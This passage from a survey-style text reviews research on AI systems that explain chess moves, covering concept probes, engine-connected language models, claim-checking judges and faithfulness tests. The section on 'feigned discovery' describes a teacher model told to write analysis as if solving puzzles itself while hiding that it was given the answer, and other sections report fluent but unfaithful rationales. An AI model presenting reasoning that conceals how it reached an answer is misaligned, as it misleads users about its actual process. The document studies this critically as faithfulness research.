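The two systems in the middle row differed only in the tags, so that row shows what the tags contributed. With 100 comparisons, results of 54% and 55% could easily be due to chance. The tags also controlled the length and type of the comment, so even a real preference might not come from Leela's information. The first row gives reason to doubt the test itself, because a model that couldn't see the board still won at least a third of the comparisons. This is probably because many chess comments are vague enough to fit almost any position.

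### Passing concepts from Leela's network

Concept probes are one way to get the reasons behind an engine's verdict, which an explanation needs. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) used them to tell GPT-4o which aspects of a move to discuss.

The 21 concepts are terms from Stockfish 8's hand-built evaluation, such as mobility, space, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Kim and colleagues scored 200,000 positions from Lichess with Stockfish 8. For each concept, they kept the highest-scoring 5% of positions and the lowest-scoring 5%. They then trained a probe to separate the two groups, using activations from the last layer before the outputs of a Leela network called T78. The probe's weights form the concept vector.

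The vectors classified positions correctly 91% of the time on average. Accuracy was close to 100% for space and mobility but only 75% for Black's bishops and 74% for White's queens, where guessing would give 50%. The task is easier than it would be in a game because it leaves out the middle 90% of positions, where a concept is neither very strong nor very weak.

To choose concepts for a particular move, the system compares Leela's activations before and after it. If v is a concept vector and z stands for the activations, the change in the concept's score is

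Δ = v · z(after) − v · z(before)

The concepts with the largest changes go to the top of the list. This resembles the subtraction in QBKG, but without the coefficients that QBKG used to convert each difference into points of its own score. Suppose a move raises the score for space by 0.9 and lowers the score for king safety by 0.4. Space comes first on the list. But if a unit of space is worth 5 centipawns in Leela's evaluation and a unit of king safety is worth 50, the move gains 4.5 centipawns in space and loses 20 in king safety. The concepts that changed most therefore aren't necessarily those that mattered most to the evaluation. The ranking also uses only the position right after the move, so it can miss reasons that appear later in the line.

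The prompt gives GPT-4o the position, the move, the engine's evaluation and the selected concepts, along with worked examples and a request to reason step by step. It also lists every attack on the opponent's pieces, which discourages comments about pieces that don't exist. Kim and colleagues wanted the step-by-step reasoning to keep GPT-4o from using concepts wrongly ranked near the top. This probably makes the comments more sensible, but GPT-4o can also drop a concept that affected Leela's evaluation because it seems implausible.

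In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. Without help, GPT-4o wrongly commented that the move avoids exchanges. Given the engine's evaluation, it wrongly claimed that the queen threatens to capture on f1. When the system also gave it three concepts (pawns, Black's passed pawns and the safety of White's king), GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3. This comment mentions pressure on White's position but not White's king.

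### Which errors the concepts removed

Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correct | Relevant | Complete | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| The 2018 system | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
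| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The concept-guided comments were about as correct as forum users' comments, although nearly twice as long. The 2018 system's comments were just as correct, but mainly because it wrote too little to make many mistakes.

The players also marked the kinds of errors they found.

| Error | GPT-4o | With engine evaluation | With concepts too |
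|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves or missing pieces | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged tactics or immediate gains | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantages | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong evaluation of the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

Errors about long-term advantages did not become rarer, even though space, mobility and pawn structure are long-term matters. The improvement came in tactics and references to the board. Kim and colleagues describe the two simpler systems as GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation, so the list of attacks may account for part of the gain. Raters could also have been mistaken in marking some evaluations wrong. Lee and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers sometimes rejected accurate comments because the workers disagreed with Leela.

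Another test shows how a concept helps. In 1,000 positions where one move gives checkmate, GPT-4o found the move 56% of the time, and 74% when the prompt added only that such a move existed. The hint didn't say which piece to move, so GPT-4o still had to find the move itself. Similarly, when GPT-4o turns "White's king safety" into a sentence about a particular threat, the topic may come from Leela's network, but the threat is GPT-4o's own analysis. Cui and colleagues also found that descriptions based purely on concepts are limited as a way to communicate a strategy.

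### Passing the solution and hiding that it was given

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, used puzzle solutions from the chess engine Stockfish to create training texts for a small language model called C1. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher model, each puzzle and its solution, along with the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty and its tactical theme, such as a fork. They told it to write four to ten sentences of analysis as if it were finding the solution itself, without mentioning engine scores or revealing that it had received the answer.

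Tang and colleagues call this feigned discovery. They wanted C1 to learn to reach a solution instead of justifying one it already had. C1 first learned to imitate about 39,000 of these texts. It then practiced on other puzzles, earning a reward whenever its first move matched Stockfish's.

| Model | Correct first moves in 900 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the hints | 40.8% |
| C1 after imitating the texts | 40.9% |
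| C1 after practice | 48.1% |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% |

C1 overtook its teacher while writing fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle, against several thousand for Gemini 3 Flash. In smaller trials with 8,000 texts, accuracy fell from 20.1% to 16.3% without feigned discovery, and from 20.1% to 17.6% when the teacher also received Stockfish's lines for other moves. A contrastive explanation needs those lines, but Tang and colleagues found that they added noise. The teacher therefore wrote C1's training texts with reliable information about why the solution works, but had to guess why the alternatives fail.

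The training texts are unfaithful by design. They describe a process of discovery that didn't take place, since the teacher already had the answer, which Stockfish had found by searching a large number of positions. C1, by contrast, doesn't receive the solution and writes its analysis before giving a move, so the analysis could influence the choice. The reward doesn't measure whether it does, and a good move earns full reward even if the analysis is nonsense.

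Tang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning is less faithful on hard puzzles. They point out that practice improved the results on easier puzzles but not on the hardest ones, where accuracy fell from 26% to 22%, a difference of only four puzzles out of 100. Practicing mainly on hard puzzles also raised overall accuracy by just 1.1 points, compared with 7.2 for a balanced selection. Unfaithful reasoning could explain these results, but so could the training method, because a model gets little reward to learn from when it rarely solves the puzzles.

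### What a text summary of the engine's output leaves out

All these systems except the one by Zang and colleagues describe the engine's output to the language model in text. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is lost by doing this. It introduced LLAMIA, a system in which a language model can query Leela about the current position or the position after a possible move. Leela returns a text with its top moves and their scores, along with activations from its second-to-last layer, which a small network converts into 32 vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words.

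They also trained a second version that receives only the text. Harini and colleagues call the performance gap between the two versions the "verbalization debt". The table shows part of their comparison. The first two columns show correlations with how difficult Lichess players found a set of puzzles and how much they liked them. The last column shows another language model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of commentary on whole games.

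| What the language model receives | Difficulty | Interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from an engine | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Vectors that describe only the board | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Text from Leela | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Text and activations from Leela | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

As the second row shows, LLAMIA's results also fell toward those of the text-only version when Harini and colleagues shuffled its 32 extra vectors. This rules out the possibility that any 32 vectors would have helped, so the content of the activations affects what LLAMIA writes. The result is better evidence of a causal link to the engine than a successful probe, but it doesn't show that a particular reason in a comment was the basis for Leela's judgement.

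The size of the gap depends on what the text includes. The text-only version received moves, scores, winning chances and expected lines, but no concepts, threats or comparisons of features. A richer text might have reduced the gap, so the experiment doesn't prove that the missing information can't be put into words. The results for interest are also hard to interpret. A small network that Harini and colleagues trained directly on the same layer of Leela couldn't predict interest at all (a correlation of −0.07), so the activations don't contain a rating that LLAMIA could simply copy.

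The two versions also learned to use the engine differently. When LLAMIA wrote commentary, its most common strategy, used in 40% of cases, was to try a hypothetical move, query Leela about the resulting position and compare that position with the original. The text-only version mostly adopted Leela's first choice, whatever the task. LLAMIA's strategy is a good basis for contrastive explanations because it gives the language model information about the alternative.

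The text-only version also tended to write more about moves that changed the score. It wrote too much about shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and missed sacrifices and strong quiet moves that left the score about the same. LLAMIA wrote more about moves that abruptly changed features such as king safety and pawn structure. In effect, the two versions had learned different explanation thresholds.

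Twelve players rated at least 1700 also compared the two versions' commentary, and they preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 comparisons. Its lead was larger for insight (1.7 points) than for accuracy (1.1 points). Harini and colleagues conclude that a text summary preserves what is happening on the board better than why a move is strong. Passing activations avoids the loss between the engine and the language model, but some information is still lost between the language model and the reader because the commentary itself is text.

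### Connecting a language model to every layer of Leela

QUEEN, the system by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives its language model much fuller access to the engine than LLAMIA does. LLAMIA receives 32 vectors from one layer, and only on request, while QUEEN's language model can draw on every layer of a Leela network for every word it writes.

The Leela network has 240 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and produces activations for each of the 64 squares. The language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and had little or no training in chess. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 connecting blocks between its layers. Early layers of the language model receive activations from early layers of Leela, and later ones from later layers. In simplified form, each block performs the calculation

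d ← d + tanh(α) × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₆₄e₆₄)

where d is the language model's current activation, each e is a converted activation for one square, and each w is the weight that the block gives that square. This mechanism, in which one network selects information from another, is called cross-attention. The weights depend on d, so the block can draw on different squares when the next word is about a bishop than when it is about a king. The number α starts at zero, which means that the blocks have no effect at first and the language model isn't disrupted.

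At this point the language model has access to Leela's activations but can't interpret them. Bhaskar and colleagues taught it to in four stages, using questions and correct answers generated by a program. They changed only the connecting blocks and some new word vectors for squares and pieces.

| Stage | Example of a question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
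| Possible moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves after one to eight given moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

The last two stages prepare the model to discuss variations, because a comment on the third move of a line has to describe a position that isn't on the board. A few questions from earlier stages stay in the training data so that the model can still answer them.

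The model depended on both Leela's activations and the questions. Bhaskar and colleagues compared versions after a first round of training on explanations. The complete model chose a good first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. A version given a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations did so in 9.7%, and a version with the activations but without the questions did so in 1.3%.

### Merging the explanations of three moves

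Next, Bhaskar and colleagues taught the model what an explanation looks like. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze 15,000 positions and kept the 8,602 analyses that recommended a legal and reasonably good move. Each analysis contains prose followed by a best move, an expected line, a few promising moves and a numerical evaluation. After training on these, the model wrote fluently but often recommended weak or illegal moves.

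They then improved the model in seven rounds. One round works as follows:

1. The current model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are bad, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If it recommends a mistake in one of those positions, the process starts again from there, because the model first has to learn to handle that position. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected winning rate by at least 10%.
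4. Otherwise, a larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position, without adding any chess analysis of its own.
5. Stockfish compares the line in the merged explanation with the line the model gave at first. If the new line is better where the two diverge, the merged explanation becomes training material for the next round.

This method applies the minimax rule to text. In the example given to Qwen, the three evaluations from the opponent's side are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68. For the player these are +2.25, −1.03 and −2.68, so the first move is best. The merged text explains why that move is best and what is wrong with the other two. After training on many such texts, the model can write a similar comparison from the original position alone, without first explaining the three later positions.

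### How good are the moves and the lines?

Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so it could easily be off by 100 points. This may explain why QUEEN's rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round. The total gain of 915 points is far too large to be due to chance.

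Bhaskar and colleagues also checked the moves and lines in 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions. The table shows how often the first move and the entire line were free of mistakes.

| Model | Puzzles, first move | Puzzles, entire line | Ordinary positions, first move | Ordinary positions, entire line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
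| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| C1 | 43.2% | | 38.8% | |

QUEEN clearly leads on first moves, but it leads Gemini by only 2 to 4 points on entire lines. In about 30% of ordinary positions, QUEEN recommends a sound move but supports it with a line that contains a mistake. Longer lines leave more room for error, and a mistake several moves later may not affect the recommendation. Still, these cases suggest that QUEEN often finds the right move without depending on the whole line meant to justify it.

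QUEEN plays much worse than the Leela network it is connected to. Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as a form of verbalization debt, by which they mean what is lost when a model has to put the engine's knowledge into words, even though it has access to the activations. Harini and colleagues use the term slightly differently.

### Reasons from an evaluator that didn't choose the move

Another version used templates instead of GPT-5.6 Sol to produce the first explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues built a small tree of variations for each position, including mistakes that a weaker player might make. For every move in the tree, they calculated how the features of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation changed and described up to three of the largest changes. One template text describes a knight move as centralizing the knight, leaving an enemy pawn undefended and giving the knight more scope.

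This version started with a higher rating, 2115 against 1782, and was still ahead after three rounds, with 2497 against 2346. The process can therefore start without a commercial language model. The template texts describe one line as better than another only if the tree includes the replies needed to justify the comparison.

But Stockfish chose the recommended move using its neural evaluator's scores, and the old evaluation's features only supplied the words. If the network scores a knight move highly because it prevents an attack, but the largest change in the old evaluation is the knight's mobility, the template will mention mobility. QBKG and the tutor by Sadikov and colleagues used very similar templates, but took their reasons from the same evaluator that had scored the moves.

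### Did the prose produce the move?

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and adds an explanation afterwards. They compared QUEEN's choice with Leela's in 1,000 positions where at least five moves were within 3% of the best in expected winning rate.

| QUEEN's move | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| Same as Leela's | 46.2% |
| Different, but among Leela's top five | 39.1% |
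| Outside Leela's top five | 14.7% |

QUEEN disagreed with Leela in 53.8% of the positions, so it doesn't always copy Leela's first choice. It could still be a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela's preferences, because the test uses only positions where the choice hardly matters. When five moves are almost equally good, such a copy would often pick a different one. Positions with one clearly best move wouldn't show whether QUEEN copies Leela either, since two independent strong players would agree there.

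Even complete independence from Leela wouldn't show that the prose produced the move. QUEEN could choose a move internally, using Leela's activations and its own training, and then write reasons that fit. This is a serious possibility because of how Bhaskar and colleagues created the training texts. When Qwen merged three explanations, the numerical evaluations had already determined the best move, and Qwen was told not to override them even if the prose made another move sound better. QUEEN thus learned from arguments written after the move had been chosen. However, prose may also have influenced the evaluations, because the model wrote each number after a paragraph of analysis.

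In one published example, little of QUEEN's prose can have influenced its choice of move. QUEEN begins with a paragraph on the position, then names the queen's move to c2 as best, and only afterwards discusses two alternatives. A language model writes from left to right, so the discussion of the alternatives can't have affected the choice. The opening paragraph could have, but it wrongly describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although knights start on b8 and g8. QUEEN may have relied on this false statement, but more likely the statement made no difference.

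Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether changing QUEEN's written analysis changes its move. One way to test this is to have QUEEN name a move without writing any analysis and count how often it chooses the same one. Another is to replace the opening paragraph of the analysis with a false one, such as a claim that White's king is in danger, and let QUEEN continue from there. If the move almost never changed, the analysis would be a commentary on a choice QUEEN makes without it. If the move changed to fit the false claim, the analysis would be part of how QUEEN chooses, and errors in it could lead to worse moves as well as mislead the reader.

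## Does fluent wording come at the cost of faithfulness?

QUEEN's analysis reads well whether or not it helped choose the move. Programs like QBKG and the tutor by Sadikov and colleagues took their reasons straight from an evaluator, but their raw output was stiff. The contrast suggests that a program must give up faithfulness to gain fluency, though part of the loss comes from arithmetic and has little to do with style.

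### What a short comment leaves out

In an earlier example, a choice depended on five contributions of +60, +25, −20, +10 and −5 points, for a lead of 70. If we ignore the signs, they add up to 120, so a comment that names the two largest covers 85 points, or 71%. But both are advantages, so the reader doesn't learn about the main drawback and would put the lead at 85 instead of 70.

| Contributions named | Share of the 120 points | Lead a reader would infer |
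|---|---|---|
| +60 | 50% | 60 |
| +60, +25 | 71% | 85 |
| +60, +25, −20 | 88% | 65 |
| +60, +25, −20, +10 | 96% | 75 |
| All five | 100% | 70 |
| +60, −20 | 67% | 40 |

A longer comment covers more of the points, but the inferred lead moves from one side of the true figure to the other. The last row shows what the rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues would select. This selection covers slightly less than the two largest contributions do, but it includes the main drawback.

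A short comment leaves things out because its length is limited, and making the wording more or less fluent wouldn't restore them. "The king is much safer and the pieces are more active" is exactly as fluent as the same sentence with "but the pawns are weaker" at the end. A program can measure this loss and tell the reader that the named features cover 71% of the total.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, built a program that shortens its reasons in this way. It splits the score from Stockfish's hand-built evaluator into its more than 100 factors, sorts them by size, and turns the top few into sentences. Before sorting, it rescales each factor using that factor's average and typical spread over 120 sample positions, which can change the order. Suppose one factor is worth 60 points here but averages 40 with a spread of 20, while another is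 worth 10 but averages 0 with a spread of 2. The first is one spread above its average and the second is five, so the program would mention the second first. The comment then describes what is unusual about the position, which may suit a lesson, but it doesn't name the factor that contributed most to the score.

### Adding reasons that the evaluator didn't use

A comment can also be unfaithful by inventing a reason. If it says that the move "prepares an attack on the king", but none of the five contributions involves an attack, that reason accounts for none of the 120 points. Anyone who has the list of contributions can spot both the omission and the invention. A neural evaluator provides no such list, so an invented reason looks the same as a real one.

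A second version of the program by Das and Chernova shows that adding factors the evaluator lacks can still be sensible. Stockfish's evaluator had no term for checkmate, so they let a chess expert supply extra factors, including checkmate. An engine normally detects checkmate in its search, so a comment that mentions it can be faithful to the engine as a whole. But the expert also gives each extra factor a weight, and the program sorts these factors together with Stockfish's own. An added factor with a large enough weight pushes one of Stockfish's own factors out of the comment.

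### The dispute over rationales

Some researchers accept invented explanations. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that a program should explain its behavior as if a person had performed it. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, which produced 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons. The researchers wrote a grammar that produced sentences like the players' and trained a neural network to generate a suitable one for each situation.

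On new situations, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched in 17% to 20%. This accuracy measures whether a sentence suits what is happening in the game, not whether it gives the playing program's reasons. Ehsan and colleagues say that the sentences don't have to give those reasons.

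The best argument for explanations that may not reflect how a program chose its move is that people explain themselves the same way. We often don't fully know the causes of our own behavior and make up a plausible reason when someone asks, yet listeners still learn something from it. A strictly faithful answer from a program that learns by trial and error might be that the action had the highest estimated value, which is of no use to most people. A rationale is also quick to produce. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the word "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because the old word suggests making excuses. They also accept that users who need a deeper technical account may need other methods too.

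According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), 53 people watched videos of three programs that explained their actions in different styles. In the 2017 design, the three programs behaved identically, but one gave rationales, one only announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants found the rationales most satisfying. None of the programs gave faithful reasons in ordinary language, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people would prefer a rationale to a readable explanation that was also faithful.

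The 2019 study had two versions of the rationale generator. One received only the 7×7 grid of squares around the frog, which is all a playing program needs to learn the game well. The other received the whole screen and gave longer, more detailed reasons, which participants generally preferred. But the second version can mention a log at the far edge of the screen. If the playing program saw only the 7×7 grid, that log can't have been a reason for its move, even if the explanation sounds sensible.

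In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that important decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Separate explanations of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, she reasoned, because an explanation that matched the model's calculation perfectly would be the model itself. A user who doesn't know which explanations are wrong can't safely rely on any of them.

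In chess, her argument is strongest when a reader trusts a comment because of the engine behind it. Stockfish's strength is a good reason to believe that its move is good, but not that an explanation another program made up afterwards is correct. Her remedy would also sacrifice less than it may seem, because programs with Stockfish's old hand-built evaluator were already far too strong for any human, and a learner would hardly miss the extra strength from the neural one.

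The two positions partly address different needs. A student who wants to know why a move is good can use any true and relevant statement about the board, wherever it came from, but a rationale is no use to a programmer who wants to know why an engine made a mistake. Even the student needs the statement to be true, and someone has to check that separately because a reliable engine doesn't make the rationale reliable.

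### Checking each claim against the board

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, August 2026) describes ACT-Eval, a method for such checks. A language model first splits a comment into separate claims, and each claim into facts that a program can check. The judge, GPT-5.4, then uses more than 15 chess tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a variation or get a score from Stockfish. In one example, the comment says that a queen moving to e4 takes a central position, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen does stand in the center, but it doesn't attack b4 and a pawn blocks the file, so one of the three facts is correct.

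The test set has 325 pairs of a position and a move. Seventy-five come from a textbook by Irving Chernev and 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates tournaments. For these 125, experts checked a list of the important ideas in the original annotations. The remaining 200 pairs come from 100 positions where strong amateurs are likely to choose a wrong move. Each position is paired once with the best move and once with the probable mistake.

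The language models had to explain each move to a club player. They received the position and the move, either alone or with access to the chess tools before writing. The error rates in the table are shares of the checkable facts, and coverage is the share of the experts' ideas that a comment included.

| Model | Errors without tools | Errors with tools | Coverage without tools | Coverage with tools |
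|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | | 16.0% | |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | | 13.9% | |

The tools made every model that used them more accurate, but they didn't reliably improve coverage, which never rose above 58.3%. Gemini's coverage fell, mainly because it used up its allowance of tool calls on 25 of the 125 positions and wrote nothing for them. Many of the false statements therefore came from missing information about the board, but a model can have all the facts and still leave out the important ones.

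One test position shows the difference. Black moves the queen to h4 with check to force White's king to g1. Black's rook can then take a bishop with another check and uncover an attack on White's queen. One comment explained this. Another said that Black's queen and rook were active and White's king was exposed, and called the move the start of a mating attack. That comment reads well, ACT-Eval found no false claims in it, and a reader would take it for a complete explanation, but it never mentions the rook's capture.

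The ideas that a model missed could still be put into words. When Hebbar and colleagues took the best comment from any system for each position, coverage rose to 83.1%.

A comment on a move needs some judgment of it, so models without tools also had to guess whether a move was good, because they had no engine evaluation. Among 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only 5 of them were bad. With tools, it criticized 43, including all 41 bad ones.

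The error rates are easy to underestimate because readers take in whole claims, and one false detail makes a claim wrong. Even with tools, only 59.4% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct in every detail, up from 53.9% without them. The judge also makes mistakes. Four players rated 1800 to 2200 on Lichess checked 50 of its verdicts. When the judge called a claim false, each player agreed in 83% to 94% of cases, but when it called a claim correct, they agreed in only 14% to 57%. Of the 29 claims that all four players confidently called false, the judge failed to identify 21%, compared with 48% without tools. It was stricter on coverage than two of the players, so human judges would probably score the best systems somewhat above 58.3%.

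The three strongest Western models in the table date from the first half of 2026 and already have successors, which may have lower error rates. The two Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because with it on, they usually ran out of space before writing a comment.

ACT-Eval measures truth and coverage, not faithfulness. The researchers supplied the move, so the language model was not explaining a choice of its own. The tools gave it Stockfish's scores and lines, but not the reasons behind the scores.

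### Judges that reward good prose

Fluency also makes errors harder for an automatic judge to detect. Kim and colleagues introduced one such judge, GCC-Eval, which uses a language model to rate comments for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, with an engine's analysis and a human comment for reference. Hebbar and colleagues found that it gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent comment in which two of the three main claims were false.

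They then compared the two methods on 1,948 comments. In 451 of these, at least half of the checkable facts were wrong, yet GCC-Eval still rated a third of them highly for relevance. The problem was clearest with GPT-5.4 without tools. GCC-Eval gave a high relevance score to 96.9% of all its comments and to the same share of its mostly wrong ones, so readers could not use the score to tell which of the model's comments to believe.

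Factual correctness isn't one of GCC-Eval's four scales, and a false comment can be relevant. But GCC-Eval also differed from people on relevance. In the original study by Kim and colleagues, it gave unaided GPT-4o's comments 0.79 for relevance and forum users' comments 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges gave them 0.49 and 0.52. GPT-4o's polished prose apparently inflated its GCC-Eval score.

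The human ratings for clarity and fluency, set beside those for correctness, bear directly on the supposed trade-off:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Clarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

These results don't suggest that GPT-4o had to write less fluently to be correct. When it received better information, its comments became both more correct and more fluent. Without that information, its comments were more fluent but less correct than those of forum users. The gain in fluency may be partly a halo effect, since a comment that makes sense is more pleasant to read, and the raters agreed much less about fluency than about correctness. These results come from a 2024 model.

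### QUEEN's ratings

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the prose of QUEEN and four other models from 1 to 5. The first column of ratings covers the moves and variations in the text, and the second covers its use of chess concepts. Calling a move a fork when it attacks only one piece would lower the second rating.

| Model | Variations | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
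| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The judge's instructions define a 3 for concepts as text that is generally correct but has serious errors, and a 2 as text made up mostly of false motifs. QUEEN scored 2.76, although it chose better moves than any of the other four models. C1 wrote almost perfect English, but most of its concepts were false. Apart from QUEEN, all the models scored between 4.94 and 4.99 for fluency, so a reader could not tell from the quality of the prose which of them were reliable.

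QUEEN probably scored low on concepts because its training didn't check them, as Bhaskar and colleagues also suspect. Stockfish checked QUEEN's lines of play in every round, and over seven rounds they reached the level of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But no step checked whether a "fork" was really a fork, so false concepts could pass from one round to the next.

The ratings should be treated with some caution, because the judge was also one of the systems being rated and gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. It had also written the first explanations that QUEEN learned from. The judge did have Stockfish's three best moves and their lines, but these should have helped it more in rating variations than in rating concepts.

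### Guessing the move from its explanation

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to work out which move it is about. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) used this idea to test explanations of moves in 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, with calculations, and as a teacher would. A program then deleted the moves from each explanation, and a language model had to guess the chosen move from the position and the remaining text.

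When GPT-4.1-mini guessed from its own explanations, it named the original move in 38% to 40% of cases and the puzzle's correct solution in only 6% to 9%. The explanations may not be why it repeated its original move so often, because a model that sees the same position twice may choose the same move twice, with or without an explanation. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered the original move in only 6% to 10% of cases.

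Parfenova tested these two models under several control conditions on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each model's first guess matched the move GPT-4.1-mini chose.

| What the guessing model saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Position and explanation with moves deleted | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
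| Position and complete explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the information about the move was in the move names. Without them, the explanation added one to three percentage points to what the models could guess from the position alone, a gain that could be due to chance. The drop from 68% to 7% is somewhat exaggerated, because Llama often failed to name any readable move. If we count only the cases where it named one, the drop is still very large, from about 77% to 17%.

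Fluent prose about the wrong position can also make a model's choice of move worse. In a separate experiment on the same 50 puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move, both from the position alone and after reading an explanation from a different puzzle. The irrelevant explanation reduced how often the correct move was among its top three, from 42% to 26% for brief explanations, from 40% to 22% for the calculating style, and from 36% to 30% for the teaching style. This makes it more plausible that false statements in QUEEN's opening paragraph affect its moves, although Qwen2.5-32B was reading another model's text and not its own.

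Familiar chess vocabulary also made the explanations more distinctive without making the moves better. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations often mentioned expected themes, such as promoting a pawn or bringing the king into play. When they did, the guessing model recovered the move in 55% of cases, compared with 26% otherwise. The chosen move was correct in 14% of cases with these themes and 11% without them. In rook endings, the guessing model also recovered the move more often when the explanation mentioned expected themes, but those moves were correct less often.

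These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Most of the models Parfenova tested were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, and only about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal. A stronger model might explain a correct move precisely enough for a reader to identify the move without being told its name.

Being able to guess a move from its explanation is also only indirect evidence that the explanation is faithful. A model could choose a move from a learned pattern, then generate an explanation that fits only that move, and the explanation would pass. A faithful explanation might fail because its reason applies to several moves. For example, "My king has to reach the center" could be the true reason for a king move that has two equally good alternatives. Deleting moves from the explanation can also remove real reasons, since a threat to promote a particular pawn is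 hard to describe without naming its square.

### Testing whether the named concepts matter

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness more directly, by looking inside the model that wrote the explanation to check whether the concepts named in it affected the model's answer. The researchers applied this test to sorting news articles and legal documents by topic, not to games.

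The test on news articles works as follows:

1. The model assigns a topic to an article and explains its choice.
2. A second language model lists the concepts in the explanation.
3. For each concept, the researchers average the first model's activations over texts that contain it and over texts that don't. The difference between the two averages is the concept's direction.
4. They subtract this direction from the activations while the model processes the article, a little at first and then more, and record how likely the original answer remains.
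5. A concept counts as important if its removal has a clear effect on that probability. The explanation's score is the share of its concepts that are important.

The published formula counts a concept when removing it makes the answer more likely, which is presumably a sign error. A chess version could test a comment that names king safety, a passed pawn and an open file. If removing the directions for the first two made the chosen move less likely and removing the third changed nothing, the comment would score 2 out of 3.

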